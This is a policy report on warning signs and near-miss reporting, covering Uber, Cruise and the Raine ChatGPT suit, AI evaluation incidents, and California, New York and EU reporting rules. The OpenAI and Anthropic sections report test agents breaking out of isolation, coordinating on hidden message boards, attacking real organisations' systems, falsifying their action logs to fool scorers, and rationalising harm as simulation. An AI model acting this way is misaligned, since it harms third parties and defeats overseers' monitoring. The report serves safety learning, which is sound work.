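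According to Packt, Miller had already written a report on a near-crash in November 2017 and was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time". In the email he complained that senior managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or even weeks. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he also proposed putting a second person back in each car.

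That proposal closely matched the eventual cause. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that this removed a safeguard. Uber brought the second operator back when it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after Miller's email.

The collision rate was a much poorer guide. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In two more, a passer-by vandalised it. That leaves one car that struck a bent post and one whose operator swerved into a parked car to avoid an oncoming vehicle. An engineer who studied these 37 events would have worked on rear-end collisions, not on pedestrians. (The total is also hard to square with damage every other day, which would mean about 14 events in February alone. Some of Miller's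 cases may have happened while people were driving.)

Several other signals were reassuring. The road had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but by the rule of three, that many trips without a death would rule out only risks above about 1 in 17,000 per trip, and some of the trips had two operators in the car. The operator had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for late 2017. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control within three seconds of the software alerting her that it was disengaging, so her takeovers would have suggested that she was paying attention.

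The camera pointed at her, however, showed that she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads that night looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same road where the crash later happened. Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed such videos, and the NTSB found no evidence that they had ever watched hers. They had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, usually by checking after somebody reported a possible violation. So Uber knew that some operators used their phones, but not how many. It is unknown whether her earlier videos would have shown the same behavior, because the NTSB analyzed her glances only for the last trip.

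Uber could have found the gap in its software without statistics. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. Jaywalkers were an edge case only for the software, because its designers had left out something that the people training the operators knew was common.

### Cruise and the wrong kind of warning

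On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

There had been plenty of public warnings about Cruise by then, including the stalls and the fire engine collision that led it to halve its fleet in August. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, gave another example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). She said Cruise had expanded into San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses, which have a flexible joint in the middle.

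These events supported a general worry that the software handled unusual situations badly, but they gave little sign of the particular fault, which was that the car couldn't detect a person underneath it. People had complained angrily that the cars stopped and wouldn't move, whereas on 2 October the car should have stayed where it was. An engineer trying to reduce stalls might well have made the cars more likely to pull over.

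Halving the fleet was a sensible response to a vague warning because it reduces exposure to every kind of failure, including unforeseen ones, but it leaves the risk per mile unchanged.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

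Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to earlier events, but OpenAI describes these in its own technical report:

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | No response described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network | On-call responders | Traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
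| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared software service | Incident responders | Found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and fixed the weakness |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Incident responders | Stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |

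OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The agents set up a new message board the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Unlike Cruise's stalled cars, these signals matched the later failure almost exactly. Both involved the same service, the same kind of evaluation and agents pooling information to get round a barrier. OpenAI treated the July outage mainly as a security hole and closed the hole, but within days the agents had found another one in the same service. As with the close calls near Reagan airport, knowledge of the warning signs was split among different people. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in May, and the on-call responders had identified one in June, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet appreciate its importance.

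The 27 June alert behind the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could also be explained innocently. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and an agent probing a network looks a lot like an agent taking that test. Stopping every evaluation that set off such an alert might have meant stopping most evaluations.

Another precursor, the share of tasks that were impossible, could be measured before any agent started work. The hacking test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that agents with impossible tasks explored widely for ways to cheat and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The May activity had also begun with agents that couldn't complete their tasks because they had no access to the files they needed. The share of impossible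 tasks is a leading indicator in the strict sense of HSE's guide, since engineers can check it routinely before anything goes wrong.

One kind of signal was missing because OpenAI chose to run the agents without the safeguards and automatic reviews it uses in its products. It wanted to measure what the agents could do. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

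Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples they found were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Still, every log-based indicator depends on an accurate log, and an agent can deliberately create the kind of gap that a car leaves by accident when it fails to detect a cyclist.

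The logs were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 of computing credits over six days. They warn that the model made errors they took some time to notice and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

### Warnings nobody had read

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

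The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next. By then, the evidence had been in the logs for up to about three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had noticed the incidents before the search. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed either.

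The immediate cause was a mistaken belief among staff at both companies that the test environment had no internet connection. Anthropic's instructions to Claude repeated the error. This was a clear case of user confusion, but nobody complained, because everyone was satisfied with the system as they misunderstood it.

Claude's written reasoning contained clues. In all four runs of one incident, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but continued. In another, Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A monitor that searched the reasoning for statements like these during the tests might have stopped both incidents. Only the third model, an internal research version, stopped by itself after concluding that its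 target was real.

A fourth case came to light in August. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first search had missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found while collecting material for METR. The incident happened in January 2026, before the others, and involved the same outside company and the same route to the internet as one of them. If someone had read the January transcript at the time, the companies could have closed that route months earlier.

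A monitor based on the first three cases might have missed the fourth. The January model, an early version of Opus 4.6, never described its surroundings as a simulation, and it considered the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party in only 1 percent of its reasoning. Unlike the others, it repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from doing so. Repeated attempts to quit merit their own alert, much like a robotaxi's requests for help.

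Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the unread transcripts to sampling: the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47 percent chance of including at least one of the six bad runs, and a random hundredth about a 6 percent chance. When a single run can do serious damage, some automatic check has to cover every run.

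Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. These dismissals were overrides, and the resulting drop in open warnings would have looked like progress. Anthropic suspects that flaws in training contributed to the incidents, because models that learn to cheat on broken tasks may also become more willing to do harm to complete a task. It had already described two of the behaviours involved, recklessness and motivated reasoning, in reports published with earlier models, but it didn't know that the models could reach the internet.

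### Distress signals before a death

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged hundreds of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content, but that the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he began using it.

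If the allegation is right, the warning signal was of the same kind as the harm, and software detected it in time. The failure would then be that no person saw the flags and nothing changed because of them. OpenAI's defence doesn't really dispute the signal, since a chatbot that urges someone to seek help more than 100 times is responding to signs of distress. The two sides disagree about whether those responses were adequate and whether anything else would have saved him.

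A court's decision on liability won't establish how well such flags predict suicide, because that depends on what happened to everyone else whose messages the software flagged.

### The cases nobody investigates

All of these cases are known because they ended badly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the same signals appeared without a failure following.

Suppose 200 companies are testing automated systems and 10 of them have a fatal accident. Investigators find that at 9 of the 10, a manager had sent a warning email like Miller's. That sounds like a powerful predictor, but nobody has checked the other 190 companies. The table gives two possibilities:

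| | Few of the others had a warning | Most of the others had a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a warning and no death | 19 | 171 |
| Companies with a warning and a death | 9 | 9 |
| Risk of a death after a warning | 32% | 5% |
| Risk of a death without a warning | 0.6% | 5% |

The email is an excellent warning in the first case and useless in the second, but the ten accident reports would read the same in both.

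Hindsight makes the problem worse, because an investigator who knows the outcome also knows which log entries to look for and leaves out the rest. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That is probably true, but the responders on 27 June had to judge the alert without knowing what would happen on 11 July.

To find out how good each signal was, somebody would have to count the times it led to nothing:

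| Case | Signal | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | An operator looking at a phone | Operators doing the same in a random sample of videos from trips that ended safely |
| Uber | A manager's warning | Similar warnings at Uber and its rivals, including those that no serious crash followed |
| Cruise | Stalled cars and minor collisions | All such events at several robotaxi companies, with miles driven and serious injuries |
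| Hugging Face | An alert about agents probing a network | All such alerts during evaluations, including those that came to nothing |
| Claude | Unexpected internet access | All runs with an open connection, whether or not Claude attacked anything real |
| ChatGPT | Messages flagged for self-harm | All users with as many flags, and how many of them died or attempted suicide |

The Claude case comes closest to having a known denominator, because Anthropic searched every run it could identify, not just the suspicious ones. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about 1 in 23,500. But these were runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Among runs in which it did, the share that ended in a break-in must be higher, perhaps much higher. Anthropic later found other faulty test environments that its models had made use of without compromising any outside system. Calculating that share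 requires a count of such harmless cases, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

The figure for Hugging Face is only rough. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5 percent of them. That percentage is misleading as a probability because the agents acted together. They amount to one event, like the robotaxis stalled by San Francisco's power cut.

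The importance of a missing denominator depends on how burdensome the response would be. Suppose 1 in 5,000 users with many self-harm flags goes on to die by suicide. The flags would poorly predict what happens to any one person, but offering all of these users a conversation with a trained counsellor could still be worthwhile. Putting a second operator back in Uber's cars would have been expensive, but Miller's reasons for it didn't depend on a precise crash rate. It is harder to decide whether to stop an evaluation every time an agent probes a network. If only 1 alert in 1,000 comes before a break-in, a company that stops for every alert will face constant pressure to turn the alerts off.

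## Which warnings are reported, and to whom

An alert that comes to nothing, or an error that someone catches in time, usually stays inside the organisation where it happened. Outsiders can count such events only if the people who saw them report them, and those people often have reasons not to.

### More reports from fewer near misses

The number of near-miss reports a hospital receives depends on two things:

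reports = near misses × share of near misses that staff report

Suppose a hospital's triage software causes 1,000 near misses in a year, and nurses report only 5 percent of them because they expect to be blamed. The hospital then promises not to discipline anyone who files a report, and uses the reports to fix some of the faults.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 1,000 | 600 |
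| Share reported | 5% | 20% |
| Reports | 50 | 120 |
| Expected deaths, at 1 per 500 near misses | 2 | 1.2 |

Reports have more than doubled although patients are safer. A manager who saw only the reports might switch the software off. A manager could also mistake a fall in reports for an improvement in safety. A hospital could probably halve its reports within a month by disciplining two nurses, because others would then be afraid to report.

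The hospital needs a second list to separate danger from willingness to report. Suppose its doctors keep their own record of patients who arrived with the wrong urgency, and it contains 60 near misses from the second year. If nurses had reported 12 of those 60, they probably report about 20 percent of all near misses, so their 120 reports imply about 600. (Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking some fish and checking how many turn up in a second catch.) With only 60 cases, the true number could be from about 380 to 1,000. The estimate will also be too low if dramatic cases are more likely to appear on both lists.

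Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff file 7 percent of all reports and add details to another 7 percent that others had already filed. Near misses can be harder to count because they may leave no physical evidence, such as the dent or carcass that a bird strike often leaves. In the five years before the collision near Reagan airport, airline pilots reported dozens of close calls with helicopters there, but the Army's near-miss system received no reports.

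### How aviation encourages reports

Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA. NASA runs the system because, unlike the FAA, it can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence. Its staff remove names before adding a report to the public database. The FAA also agrees not to penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

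The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as dispatchers, technicians and flight attendants. International rules go further for some events, requiring investigations of near misses and forbidding investigators from assigning blame (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*).

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because people who expect a fine tend to keep quiet. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. A regulator could collect confidential reports from employees in one and complaints from the public in the other, and use only the complaints to decide whom to investigate.

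It is hard to measure how much harm near-miss reporting has prevented. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, much of aviation's safety record is due to the systematic study of past accidents and incidents. But aviation also gained collision alarms, better engines and better flight simulators over the same decades. Comparing similar airlines that started reporting programmes in different years would be a fairer test. The Reagan case shows that even many reports may not prevent a crash if nobody acts on them.

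The aviation model may also transfer poorly to AI. Protection from penalties is valuable to a pilot who could lose a licence, but an engineer at an AI company has no such licence and may be more worried about the employer's reaction or a lawsuit.

### What AI incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" as well as harm, so a near miss can qualify. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor defines incidents as requiring harm. Sidhu and colleagues report that the OECD monitor finds incidents by searching reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public. Both depend heavily on somebody noticing an event and thinking it worth publicising. News media usually don't cover a robotaxi that brakes just in time to avoid a cyclist, as they would a collision.

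Wei and Heim point out that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than AI companies, and that such databases often lack the details people need to learn from a failure. The database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions. This is a sensible way to find more incidents, but it means the monthly count can rise because one volunteer had more time to submit reports.

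The incident databases can't give a failure rate because they don't record how often people used each system. If recorded incidents double while use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third. What counts as one incident is also unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count once or many times, and the answer could greatly change a yearly total.

The databases are more useful for learning what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. The AI Incident Database's examples include a camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate and a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide. A developer who reads about the camera's error can test for it without knowing how common it is.

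Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Whether the law requires a report when nobody gets hurt

The main laws on AI incidents mostly require harm before a company has to report anything:

| Rule | Must a company report an event without harm? | Deadline |
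|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Generally not | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The duty covers "serious incidents", as in the act | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California's SB 53 | Only for some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours |

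The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance, gives early detection of risks as one aim of the act's reporting duty for high-risk systems. But the act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. If the act applied to the hypothetical triage system, the provider would have to report the death of the woman with the heart attack, but not the version in which a nurse caught the same mistake in time.

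The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) spells out what the act requires from makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its safety chapter, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises its deadlines. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but that doesn't show that it was required to.

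AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm. For example, the law would not require a report if thieves copied a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and nobody got hurt.

The fourth kind does not require any harm to have occurred. The model must deceive its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

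California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why this reading is plausible. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have just used every available means to complete their task. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Some agents falsified records to fool the automatic scorer, which makes deception easier to argue but does little to meet the catastrophic risk condition.

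Arnold and Llerena object that a developer would often have to investigate an incident thoroughly just to find out whether the law requires a report. The report is meant to get that information to the government in the first place.

Changing the reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. New York's law, in the text published by the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that a critical incident has happened, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's gives them 15 days from when they discover the incident. Under both laws, a company that never reads its logs may never trigger the deadline. Anthropic identified its own agents' break-ins only because it searched old transcripts.

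Gomez and colleagues tested a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents and compared the criteria with existing rules. They concluded that SB 53's deception clause was the only trigger in that law or the AI Act that clearly required a report without confirmed harm. They contrasted this with international health rules, which require a country to report a single case of smallpox before the death toll is known.

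Gomez and colleagues also found that rules built around single events miss harm that accumulates. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health emergency. Each conversation might fall below a legal threshold even though the weekly total would exceed any threshold. Gomez and colleagues instead propose that companies agree on categories of harm, track their rates and report abnormal changes, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. An abnormal change in a leading indicator would then create a legal duty to report, although a company could still miss users who show no sign of trouble.

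### The case for mandatory near-miss reports

In September 2026, the research group GovAI proposed changes to the American and European rules in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The paper argues that the public learned of the recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents only because companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators chose to disclose them. Its first recommendation is to make developers report near misses. The second is to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, which is when the agents broke into other organisations' systems.

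In its other five recommendations, GovAI calls for independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but OpenAI didn't reveal that the agents were its own until 21 July. Developers would also have to plan fixes and prove that they made them, and the lessons would be shared with other companies. Governments would test safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.

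OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues also conclude in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws, so a threshold that excluded one of the most informative incidents of 2026 is a weakness.

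One objection to a broad rule is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. If 1 in 100 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched had included an attempt to leave the test environment, a rule covering every attempt would have required about 1,400 reports from that company alone. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* raises a related worry about a version of the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even if it caused no harm. Under the post's interpretation, this requirement would cover every escape from a test environment, and no networked environment is perfectly secure.

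Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could reduce the burden by reporting less urgent events periodically and in aggregate, and by sending only a short notice while they are still dealing with a serious event. Aggregates could be more useful than single reports if they included the number of runs, because regulators could then calculate a rate.

Another option is to require reports only of the worst events. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a mixture of mandatory and voluntary reports. One proposal quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reports mandatory for events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, but leave near misses voluntary. This keeps the number of reports down, but how many near misses were reported would depend mainly on how willing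 each company was to report them, so the most candid company would look the most dangerous.

Vague definitions are a problem for either approach, because they can heavily affect the count, as they did for the close encounters near Reagan airport. "Near miss" is even harder to define for an AI agent, because someone has to judge what a harmless action might have led to. A short list of observable events would be easier to enforce. Gomez and colleagues suggest three that should always trigger a report: help with making weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. Theft of weights is fairly easy to recognise once detected, but loss of control isn't, and Arnold and Llerena warn against making a report depend on such a disputed idea. Requiring a report whenever an agent gains access to an outside system without permission would have covered the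 Hugging Face break-in and left less room for argument.

Companies also fear that their reports will be used against them. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The state's own AI safety law hadn't required OpenAI to report the event. The suit may be justified, but other companies could conclude that it is safer to say nothing about an incident that no victim has noticed.

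Fines for silence may not be large enough to change that. New York's are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's are at most $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Suppose a report carries a 10 percent chance of a lawsuit that costs $50 million, while hiding the event carries a 20 percent chance of a $1 million fine. The expected cost is $5 million for reporting and $200,000 for hiding. (If discovery also led to the lawsuit, hiding would cost much more, so a lot depends on how likely discovery is.)

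A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes that developers pay a deposit in advance and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. But full immunity would let a careless company escape responsibility by filing a report. Aviation's compromise seems better because it protects people who promptly report an honest mistake, but not those who cause accidents or commit crimes.

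The last objection is that a detailed report on how an agent escaped could teach attackers, or other agents, to do the same. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law for reasons like this. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary, which can leave out anything that would compromise security.

Secrecy also keeps warnings from companies that could use them. PSA, the airline whose jet crashed near Reagan airport, couldn't see the FAA's radar data on close encounters, and AI developers could miss each other's warnings in the same way. The Future of Life Institute describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to privately share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but it is unclear how much they use it. A regulator could immediately tell other developers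 which kind of barrier failed and hold back the exact method until they had fixed the problem.

### What targets do to the signals

Any of the four signals becomes less reliable once someone's pay or permit depends on it, because there is usually a cheap way to improve the number:

| Target | A cheap way to meet it |
|---|---|
| Fewer near misses | Make the report form longer, or blame whoever fills it in |
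| Fewer edge cases | File the loose horse under "animal in the road" |
| Less user confusion | Hide the complaint button |
| Fewer overrides | Require a written reason for each one |

If staff are given a target for more reports, they will meet it by reporting trivial events, and someone then has to find the serious ones among them.

Targets have led people to hide even serious injuries. A safety manager for a contractor at the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear plants kept more than 80 injuries, including broken bones, from being recorded properly. The contractor collected over $2.5 million in safety bonuses based on the false figures. A jury convicted the manager of fraud, and in 2013 a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

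The fear of penalties can have the same effect at an AI company. After the crash of October 2023, Cruise's report to federal regulators didn't mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. The company later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Investigators could expose both cases because the injuries left medical records and the car recorded video. A hidden near miss often leaves much less evidence. An organisation that wants honest reports should therefore not base bonuses or permits on the number of reports, and should penalise only people who conceal events. If it needs a number to judge managers by, it could use the share of planted errors that staff catch, which is harder to fake as long as someone outside the department plants the errors.
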